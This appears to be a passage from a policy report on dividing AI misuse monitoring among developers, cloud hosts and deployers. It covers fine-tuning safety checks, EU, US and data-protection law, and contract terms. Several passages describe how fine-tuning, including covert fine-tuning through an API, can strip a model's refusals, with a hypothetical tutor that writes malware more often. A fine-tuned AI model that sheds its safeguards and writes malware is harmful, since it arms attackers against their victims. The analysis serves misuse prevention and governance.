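|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not public | Optional safeguard that nobody required |
| FoloToy's bear | PIRG | PIRG | Not public | Possibly a misread boundary |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | Anthropic | About three weeks on one key | Possibly a misread boundary with a supplier |
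| Hacktivist | Anthropic | Anthropic | One month | Mostly owners' negligence |
| AI vendor's keys | Anthropic | Anthropic | Four days for the follow-on campaign | Mostly the vendor's negligence |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Anthropic | Anthropic | At least ten days | None, as the deployer was the misuser |

Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. CyberScoop's article on the hacktivist and The Record's article on Storm-2139, *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, both report what the developer or platform said. Neither independently confirms when the misuse began or whether a customer had complained earlier.

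Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel cases it has found, which "aren't typical misuse." They probably overrepresent espionage and underrepresent small frauds, such as those run through a tutoring app. Microsoft wrote its complaint to win a case against the thieves, so it had little reason to examine whether its own default settings had helped them. Neither account can show how often misuse passes through deployers, or what share of it the developer usually catches.

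The published cases may also understate how much deployers catch. Suppose that criminals steal 100 keys from deployers in a year. The deployers notice 40 of the thefts on their bills, replace the keys and tell no one. The developer catches 20 others and publishes five. Nobody notices the remaining 40. Deployers caught twice as many thefts as the developer, but anyone reading the published cases would see only five, all caught by the developer, and might conclude that deployers notice nothing.

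FoloToy is the main exception, because an outside group, PIRG, found the problem and had a strong incentive to publicise it. PIRG could find it by buying the toy and talking to it. Outsiders can't inspect the traffic on a stolen key, so they are unlikely to correct this part of the record by chance.

To measure how often a developer detects stolen keys, testers could use 20 deployers' keys as a thief would, with the owners' permission but without telling the developer or the deployers' own staff. If the developer caught four of the 20, its detection rate would be about 20%. If it had also caught 20 real thefts that year, the estimated total would be around 100. That estimate would be too low if real thieves hid better than the testers did. The test would also show how many deployers noticed the misuse on their own, which no developer's threat report can show.

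## Fine-tuned and self-hosted models

The thieves and resellers in these cases generally used models as their developers had released them. A deployer can also change a model. A tutoring company might fine-tune one on transcripts of its lessons, so that it explains fractions the way the company's teachers do. If a student then uses the tutor to write malware, the developer can fairly object that it never tested how the fine-tuned model behaves, but that is a poor reason not to monitor the traffic.

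### Control of behaviour and control of traffic

Fine-tuning gives the deployer some control over how the model answers, including what it refuses. The ability to read, record and block requests and answers stays with the host, the company whose servers run the model.

The developer also keeps much of its influence over the model's behaviour, because it did nearly all of the training. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. But the paper cites 2023 experiments showing that fine-tuning could cheaply remove a model's safety training, and that even harmless, widely used datasets could weaken it by accident.

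The two kinds of control can end up with different companies:

| Arrangement | Shapes the model's behaviour | Sees the traffic, besides the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned and hosted by OpenAI | OpenAI and the deployer | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on Microsoft's Azure | OpenAI and the deployer | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, fine-tuned on Amazon's Bedrock | OpenAI and the deployer | AWS |
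| Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on the deployer's own servers | Meta and the deployer | No one |

When OpenAI hosts the fine-tuned model, it has no reason to monitor less than before, and it gains a new source of evidence, the training data. If a deployer uploads 500 affectionate messages that each end in a request for money, OpenAI can infer that the deployer's product is probably meant for romance scams.

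When a deployer fine-tunes a model on a cloud platform, any evidence of misuse in the training data goes to the platform. AWS promises in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* that a customer's data never leaves AWS's environment during the process. So OpenAI doesn't see the examples that a deployer uses to fine-tune gpt-oss-20B there, even though it trained the original model.

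A developer can't monitor a model that others run from downloaded weights, but another company sometimes can. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that a service that hosts models for its users may be able to monitor those models much as an app's developer can. A Llama model can therefore lose its outside monitor if the deployer moves it from a cloud platform to an office computer.

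So the duty to monitor traffic should move when the model moves to another company's servers, but not when the model is only fine-tuned. CoSAI's matrix makes the developer accountable for fine-tuning, an assignment that fits the first row of the table much better than the last.

### Which providers still offer fine-tuning

Deployers have fewer chances to fine-tune a leading company's proprietary model than they had a year ago. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages:

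- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A customer that fine-tunes either model on 5 January 2027 will have nine days to use the fine-tuned version.

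In early 2026 Microsoft planned to keep GPT-4o deployments running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown date. In May it also announced restricted access to reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5. This method scores the model's own answers and trains it to produce more of the high-scoring ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning gives it answers to imitate.

Most of the models that customers can fine-tune in Amazon Bedrock are Amazon's own or open-weight. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, several versions of Llama and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. Customers could fine-tune Claude only in AWS's Oregon region, where Claude 3 Haiku reached end of life on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. Bedrock therefore appears to have no Claude model left to fine-tune. In November 2024, it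 was the only fully managed service that offered Claude fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

Google still offered supervised fine-tuning of some Gemini models in August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, but new models may launch without it. A customer facing the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June wrote on Google's developer forum that they could not yet fine-tune any of its successors (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*).

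These closures could affect monitoring. Some deployers will switch to a newer proprietary model and write longer instructions for it, and the host will still see everything it saw before. Others will fine-tune an open-weight model instead. Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry both offer this, so a platform can still monitor the traffic. But a deployer that has already switched to an open-weight model can easily move it to its own servers.

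### What providers check before a fine-tuned model goes live

Microsoft checks a fine-tuning job twice. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes the process:

1. Before training, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails.
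2. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories.
3. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft names the categories that failed and does not charge for the training.

Customers cannot change these thresholds, even if Microsoft has allowed them to use different content filters elsewhere. This makes sense, since a dishonest deployer would set them as high as possible.

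According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests a fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, propaganda, instructions for self-harm, and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. OpenAI also tells customers to evaluate the model themselves to check that it suits their use.

OpenAI's "illicit" category covers advice on how to commit illegal acts, which could include fraud or writing malware, but none of Microsoft's four categories covers such advice. A model that no longer refused to write malware could therefore pass Microsoft's test if it avoided content in those four categories. Microsoft's real-time filters would still check the model's traffic, but the model itself would add little protection.

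AWS's guide to fine-tuning on Bedrock mentions no safety checks on the training data or the finished model. AWS may well run checks that the guide does not describe, but a deployer should not assume that it does.

To protect customers' privacy, Microsoft does not store the training data in connection with these tests and records only whether the customer may deploy the model. If someone later misuses the model, an investigator could not tell from that record whether it had passed easily or barely.

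### How often the checks go wrong

Neither company's guide states how many harmful models its checks catch or how many harmless ones they block. Customers' complaints show that false alarms happen. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reported that OpenAI had rejected training files as unsafe although they contained no forbidden topics. The programmer had found many similar complaints but no clear explanation of what caused the rejections.

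The forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a customer who was training GPT-4.1 mini for a low-risk task, turning questions about data into analysis plans. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and this time it failed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Forum posts can't establish a false alarm rate, because customers whose models pass rarely post about it.

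Some errors are unavoidable when a provider tests a sample of a model's answers. Suppose a provider sends each model 100 test prompts and blocks it if more than five answers are harmful. (The figures are invented.) It wants to accept a model that gives harmful answers to 4% of such prompts and reject one that does so for 8%. Chance alone would produce these results:

| Test | Acceptable model blocked | Unacceptable model passed |
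|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, block above 5 | 21% | 18% |
| 1,000 prompts, block above 50 | About 5% | Almost never |

The shorter test rejects an acceptable model one time in five, on average. A dishonest customer could resubmit an unacceptable model until it passed, so a provider should count repeated failures as evidence. The longer test is much better, and its only drawback is the computing time it takes.

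A larger sample does not help if the test prompts miss the relevant behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. Checks before deployment therefore cannot replace monitoring afterwards, when the host can see what people ask the model to do.

### Three ways to regulate modification

Williams and colleagues consider three options for governments: duties on the original developer, duties on whoever modifies the model, or no new duties. They call anyone who modifies another company's model a "downstream developer". The term covers most deployers that fine-tune, as well as hobbyists who publish modified models but never run a product.

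Under the first option, the original developer would have to plan for customers modifying its model. It might test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, or leave a safety margin for the changes customers are likely to make. It might also have to watch for customers who train a model on data about chemical or biological weapons, and cut them off. Large developers have the money and expertise for this work, and several already do some of it. A regulator would have only a few companies to supervise.

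But a developer can't foresee every change, and fear of punishment may lead it to forbid harmless changes. The regulator might also be unable to act directly against a reckless modifier. Williams and colleagues also describe a loophole in which a developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company isn't allowed to use. Many of these duties are impractical for open-weight models.

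Duties on the modifier would fill some of these gaps. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, and honest companies would know what to test and document. The number of companies makes this difficult. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them modified a model. Many modifiers are small firms that could not afford a lengthy safety assessment, and modifiers that work through an API may not have enough access to the model to carry one out.

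The third option is to publish voluntary guidance and rely on tort law, under which victims can sue over careless behaviour. Guidance is quick to issue, needs no new legislation and can serve as a trial for later rules. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator predicted. But careless companies can ignore guidance, and a victim would have to prove that a developer or modifier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

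Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties on original developers wherever governments regulate them at all, and duties on modifiers only if evidence of harm accumulates. They found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to trace a harm to a modification. If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues would start with models that are already under regulation and ask two questions:

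1. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly make a significant change to the model's safeguards?
2. If not, did it have other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer?

A modifier that answered yes to either would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

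This is a sensible way to spare thousands of harmless projects, but it leaves a gap in misuse monitoring. It gives duties to the company that trained the model and the company that changed it, while the company that sees the traffic on Bedrock is AWS, which may have done neither. Williams and colleagues leave the question of regulating hosts to future research, though for monitoring it is probably the first question to settle.

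### Europe's one-third test

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is normally its developer. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model also becomes a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted by PYMNTS).

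That phrase is vague, so the Commission added a numerical test. A modifier counts as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the test as indicative. Developers often keep the original figure secret, so the guidelines set substitute thresholds for modifiers that can't know or estimate it, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

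Researchers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying three numbers: the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts), the tokens it trains on, and six. Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × 4 billion × 25 trillion = 6 × 10²³ operations

This model is small by current standards. The guidelines' examples of small models used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The model still passes the European Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model. Someone who modified it would become a provider if the modification used a third of the original total, or 2 × 10²³ operations.

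The tutoring company fine-tunes this model on 10,000 lessons of 1,000 tokens each. It goes through them three times, so the model trains on 30 million tokens:

6 × 4 billion × 30 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The company would need about 280,000 times as much training, or 2.8 billion lessons, to reach the threshold. Most deployers need far fewer than 10,000 examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses more computing power because the model has to generate many answers to be scored. Even if the company processed 1,000 times as many tokens this way, its training would still have to be about 280 times larger to reach the threshold. The threshold would be higher if the original model were larger and trained on more data.

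The test therefore exempts almost all ordinary fine-tuning. It could apply to a company that continues training a model on trillions of tokens, perhaps to teach it several new languages. Even then, the company's duties as a provider would cover only its modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, and the original provider may keep its own.

The test works well as a way to avoid burdening small firms, but it is a poor guide to misuse, since removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. Because the one-third test is only indicative, a regulator could argue that such a modification significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But a deployer that did the arithmetic above would have good reason to think it was exempt.

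### A tutor trained on harmless data

The natural principle that whoever modifies a model should answer for it is hard to apply to the tutoring company. Its 10,000 lessons contain nothing harmful, and OpenAI hosts the fine-tuned model. After fine-tuning, the model refuses slightly less often, perhaps because every lesson shows it doing as the student asks. It now gives working malware in response to 6% of malware requests, up from 1%. Only a student who keeps rewording the same request notices. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time with the original model and 46% of the time with the new one.

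There are reasons to hold the company accountable. It chose to change the model, it earns money from the change, and OpenAI told it to run its own evaluations. It would also have less reason to run them if it bore no responsibility.

But a tutoring company will test whether its tutor can explain fractions. It may not think to ask for malware, and if it did, it would not know that the original model's rate was 1%. OpenAI can test both models with the same prompts. It also knows much more about this side effect, which researchers had described by 2023, than the customers who buy fine-tuning from it.

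The rules above would not apply to the company either. It did not intentionally or knowingly alter the safeguards, and it had no reason to suspect a problem. Its fine-tuning is also far below Europe's threshold. A warning from OpenAI would change this, because the company would then have reason to believe its model was dangerous and could fairly be held responsible for launching it anyway.

The better division is for the host to test for weakened safeguards and for the deployer to act on the results. A fixed pass mark may not be enough. If OpenAI blocked models that failed more than 10% of malware prompts, the tutor would pass despite being six times as likely as the original to comply. OpenAI would have to compare the two models directly on a large enough sample of prompts. A rise from one failure in 100 prompts to six could be chance, but a rise from ten in 1,000 to 60 almost certainly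 is not.

The principle would fit better if the company had downloaded the model and run it on its own servers, because no one else could test the finished version or watch its users. It fits poorly again when the deployer downloads a model that a third party has already modified. The model library Hugging Face reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. The third party may be anonymous and can't see the deployer's traffic, so the deployer should have the duty to monitor even though it modified nothing.

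In the original case, OpenAI could also have caught the student without knowing that the safeguards had weakened. It received all ten reworded requests for malware under one user identifier, and that pattern is suspicious whether or not the model complies.

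## What the law requires of each party

OpenAI and the tutoring company could agree that OpenAI will test the fine-tuned tutor and the company will watch its students. Their agreement would settle who does the work, but it wouldn't always determine whom a regulator or court holds accountable if nobody does it. Norhashim notes that laws such as Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act limit how far a company can pass on risk by contract. Under that Act, for example, a company can't exclude liability for deaths caused by its own negligence.

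Companies can legally divide most of the daily work of monitoring as they choose. The duties they can't transfer are mostly to report harm they already know about. Very few rules require anyone to look for misuse by end users.

### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" in an unusual way. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a company that builds a product on a model as a "downstream provider" and whoever uses the finished system under its own authority as the deployer. If a school buys a tutoring app, the tutoring company is the downstream provider and the school is the deployer. A student who uses the app at home is neither, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A bank that builds a tool for its own staff can be both.

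Many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that grades pupils or screens job applicants. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The first appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The dates are now as follows:

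| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Give documentation to companies that build on a model | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Prevent the generation of certain sexual images | Providers of AI systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Monitor high-risk systems and agree terms with suppliers | Providers, their suppliers and professional users | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

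### What model developers owe

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give downstream companies enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The European Union's *Annex XII* lists the minimum this information must include, such as the acceptable use policy, the formats the model accepts and the type of data it was trained on. The tutoring company must therefore be able to find out what OpenAI forbids. Neither text requires OpenAI to tell the company when a student breaks one of those rules.

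Developers who sign the *Code of Practice* (2025, Zacherl's online edition), a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, promise to answer downstream companies' requests for necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. This is reasonable for questions about a model's limits, but it would be too slow for a deployer that has received a biology warning from OpenAI and usually has seven days to find the student responsible.

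Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's *Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from its use. The developer must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The tutoring company doesn't take on these duties by fine-tuning because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become providers of a model only in exceptional cases.

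A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Misuse can clearly count as a serious incident. In a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, the European Union refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". If a thief used a model through a stolen API key to shut down a power grid, the developer would have to report it. It is less clear whether emptying a pensioner's bank account counts as serious harm to property. The European Commission (2025) pointed out in draft guidelines for high-risk systems that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident".

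The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release to check whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from end users, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The last two are close to misuse monitoring, but they are examples, so a signatory could choose other methods.

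The Code also sets deadlines for a first report, such as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. These run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that never finds out faces no deadline. This adds to the disincentive to detect problems that economists found in security outsourcing. The Commission has tried to reduce that disincentive. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the official reporting template by the law firm act legal, filing a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but a report can still bring bad press.

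Article 55 does not explicitly require developers to search traffic for misuse. A regulator could argue that a developer can't mitigate the risks of a model's use without monitoring how people use it. This argument is strong for help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which the Code treats as systemic risks, but weak for a romance scam or a student's malware.

Signing the Code is also optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has the duties in the Act, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

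### High-risk systems

The Act comes closer to dividing monitoring between companies when a system is high-risk. The tutor would probably be in this category if it marked pupils' work and the school used the marks to decide what they study next. In that case, the European Commission's *Article 26* would require the school to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the school identified a serious incident, it would have to immediately tell the tutoring company first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. It would also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

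The tutoring company writes those instructions, so it can influence how much the school has to do. The company could ask a teacher to check each week for pupils who use the tutor for anything other than schoolwork. If the instructions cover only wrong marks, the school has little reason under Article 26 to look for malware.

Article 26 also requires the school to suspend the system and warn others if using it according to the instructions may create a serious risk. A pupil who writes malware is ignoring the instructions, so this rule may not apply. The school would still have to report the malware if it led to a serious incident, such as a shutdown at a hospital.

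If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, following those rules counts as meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty. The bank doesn't have to keep two sets of procedures, but the AI Act therefore adds little to how it watches for misuse.

The tutoring company must collect and review information about how its system works after sale. It may need OpenAI's help for this, so the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The two companies can decide how and how quickly OpenAI will send information, but they can't leave information sharing out of the agreement. The 2026 amendments make clear that a free licence does not exempt the supplier of a general-purpose model from this duty.

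A provider's duty to cooperate with customers who repurpose its system is easier to avoid. If a bank turned a general chatbot into a tool for assessing loan applicants, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate with it, including by telling it about known failures. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms could be enough to do this.

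The high-risk rules would therefore create a useful channel between companies, but only for some products and not before December 2027. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, so an ordinary writing assistant could be very useful to fraudsters and still fall outside the category.

### Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes

The clearest European duty to deal with misuse took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not offer a system made for this purpose. It also may not offer one that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

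The European Union lists possible safeguards in a recital, including refusal training, filters, abuse detection and a way for people to report material. A company that keeps control of its system, for instance through a web interface, could also follow up on misuse as far as privacy law allows. None of these measures is compulsory by itself, but an image app that did no monitoring would have trouble showing that its safeguards worked reliably, since users keep finding new ways around filters.

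The ban applies to systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. A company that sells an image app is therefore covered even if it rents the model. It can hire the model's developer to run the filters, but it remains accountable for having adequate ones. A business that just uses the app has a much lighter duty. It breaks the ban only if it uses the app for the purpose of making the forbidden material, not if such an image appears by accident.

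When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the EU's AI Office supervises both. If a tutoring company builds its product on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority normally supervises the tutoring product. When a student misuses that product, each regulator may therefore see only one company's records, just as each company sees only its own.

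### California, New York and NIST

American state laws on advanced AI apply to developers and do not cover most misuse. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

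SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It concerns dangers such as expert help with biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. A fraud ring that took $20 million from pensioners through a dozen apps would fall far below these thresholds. The law also gives no monitoring duties to the companies that build those apps.

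New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, is about catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk from NIST, the US standards agency. The first draft, from July 2024, recommended that organisations collect and respond to information about misuse after releasing a model. It focused on the model's "initial developers" but acknowledged that other parties had important roles.

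Shahi and Conner (2024), of the think tank Center for American Progress, objected to this focus. They argued that leaving out deployers would let developers ignore misuse through their APIs and "claim willful ignorance" when something went wrong. They gave the example of Snapchat's My AI chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT users could report harmful answers to OpenAI, but My AI users could report them only to Snapchat. A deployer that has broken the developer's rules has no incentive to pass complaints on. Shahi and Conner therefore wanted developers to require a direct reporting channel in every product built on their models.

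A direct channel would have been useful in a case like FoloToy's, because a parent who heard the bear discuss matches could have told OpenAI. It would help less with deliberate misuse, because a student who writes malware won't report it and the victim of a scam email doesn't know which model wrote it. Shahi and Conner also argued that companies should not offer API access if they can't monitor it and revoke it when necessary. That would be a duty to look for misuse, which NIST guidance can't impose. Shahi and Conner's complaint mainly concerns NIST's first draft, since the second, from January 2025, gave more attention to other companies in the supply chain.

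### Data breaches and bank outsourcing

Legislators have divided duties between two companies in older laws. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. A tutoring company is normally the controller of its students' conversations, and the company that runs the model is often its processor.

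If a processor discovers a breach of personal data, it must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has to notify the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The contract between them can name an email address for breach notices or set a stricter deadline, but it can't release the processor from telling the controller.

Under the GDPR, a developer must warn the tutoring company if a thief copies students' stored conversations from the developer's servers. The GDPR may not require a warning if the thief steals the company's API key and only uses it to write phishing emails, because personal data may not have leaked. Yet the second theft could be just as urgent for the company. A similar rule for misuse could require whoever confirms it to tell the affected deployer. This rule would be simple to write, but it would need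 an exception for deployers that are themselves suspects.

EU financial law goes further by prescribing the contents of contracts. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology from others. Its contracts with suppliers must cover, among other things:

- what the service is and where the supplier processes the data
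- the supplier's help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price set in advance
- cooperation with the bank's regulators
- the bank's right to end the contract

If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service. A bank can point out that it can't legally sign without these terms. A small tutoring company could ask OpenAI for the same terms, but it would have little chance of getting them. Norhashim observes that banks negotiate specific terms with AI developers because regulators hold the banks directly liable for failures.

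The law thus strengthens the weaker party in a negotiation, an advantage over voluntary frameworks such as CoSAI's. But it protects the bank's own operations and customers, so if a criminal uses the bank's chatbot to write scam emails to strangers, the required terms help only if the misuse also counts as an incident for the bank.

### Child abuse images

American law requires companies that provide online communication or computing services to the public to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. No privacy agreement can remove this duty. Companies must also preserve the reported material for a year. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined. For a very large company, the fine is up to $850,000 for a first offence and more for later ones.

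This is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even under zero data retention. A hospital could not negotiate this exception out of its agreement with OpenAI.

More than one company may have the duty to report. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells deployers that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law, and advises them to register with NCMEC or a local hotline. It also suggests deciding in advance who reviews reports and keeping records that could identify an offender. If either the tutoring company or OpenAI found such an image, it couldn't assume that the other had reported it, and a duplicate report would be a minor waste of time compared with leaving the image unreported.

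However, the duty begins only when a company knows about the material, and the same statute states that it does not require companies to monitor users or search for images. One likely reason is constitutional. If the government ordered a company to search its users' files, a court might treat the company as a government agent and exclude evidence the company found without a warrant. A general American duty to search prompts for misuse could face the same objection.

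The duty also works because there is one obvious place to send a report, and because the material, unlike attack code, is illegal in almost any context. If OpenAI had to report every suspicious request for attack code to the authorities, its reports would include the work of thousands of licensed security testers.

### Placing the duty on the cheapest preventer

Legislators who want to go beyond reporting need a way to decide who should prevent misuse. A well-known answer comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it. If a $100 guard on a machine prevents the same injuries as $1,000 of training for its users, the manufacturer should be liable. It will then fit the guard, saving society $900.

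The argument is appealing in cases of AI misuse because it puts the cost on a party that can do something about the harm and gives that party a reason to look for better methods. It also counts harm to strangers, which developers and deployers tend to leave out when they bargain only with each other.

The difficulty is that no party is cheapest for all of the work. The deployer can identify a user for almost nothing, while only the company that runs the model can compare traffic from 30 apps. Deployers also differ from each other. Suppose that a bank and a start-up each receive 100 flags a month. The bank's fraud team can review a flag for $20, the start-up has to pay a consultant $200, and the cloud platform could review either company's flags for $80 each. (These figures are invented, and all three would do the job equally well.)

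| Who reviews the flags | Bank's flags | Start-up's flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployer | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| The cloud platform | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| The bank and the platform | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |

If one rule must cover both deployers, the best is to make the platform review everything, but treating the two deployers differently would save another $6,000 a month. That saving disappears if lawyers and regulators spend more than that deciding which deployers are competent. Cost is irrelevant if the start-up sells a romance scam bot.

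Product liability law might treat the developer as a supplier, but that wouldn't settle the question either. Participants in Norhashim's roundtable compared developers to suppliers of raw materials, who have limited liability for what others make, and to component manufacturers, who have more. Neither kind of supplier normally sees how its products are used after the sale. A developer that runs its model for customers handles every request, so it can prevent some harms that a steelmaker or brake manufacturer can't. The comparison with a supplier fits much better when the deployer runs the model on its own servers.

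A workable compromise would make the company that runs the model accountable for detecting serious misuse, but let it delegate reviews to deployers that can do them well. The platform in the example could pay the bank to review its own flags, but would remain accountable if the bank ignored them. Under EU financial law, a bank that outsources work likewise remains responsible for it.

This rule would also have drawbacks. A platform responsible for every customer might refuse small ones it couldn't assess, including honest counselling services and toy makers. It might also demand to store more text. Limiting the duty to serious misuse would reduce both problems, as would protecting a platform that followed a reasonable procedure and still missed something. The rule would not affect a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home.

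## Contract terms and remedies

Until legislators adopt such a rule, contracts largely determine how a developer, a cloud platform and a deployer divide monitoring. A useful contract assigns each duty to a company, lets the other company check the work, and states what happens if the work isn't done. For example, a contract might require a night guard to make a round every hour and scan a tag at each door, so that the owner can discover a missed round before a burglary happens. It might also deduct a day's pay for a missed round.

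The standard terms of large AI companies assign many duties to deployers but give them few ways to check the provider's monitoring and little compensation if it fails.

### Who answers for end users

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a deployer responsible for all activity under its account. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and summarises them partly with AI, dates this version to June 2025 and had recorded no change by October 2026. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also makes the deployer responsible for anyone who reaches the model through its app. AWS also requires a customer that learns of a violation by an end user to suspend that person's access immediately.

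Microsoft comes closest to requiring deployers to look for misuse. In a 2025 code of conduct, it tells customers to detect fraudulent behaviour when people open accounts and afterwards, to put "strong technical controls" on inputs and outputs, and to give users a way to report abuse. Customers who suspect abuse must report it to Microsoft immediately. But the code doesn't define "strong", so a tutoring company couldn't tell from it whether one content filter was enough.

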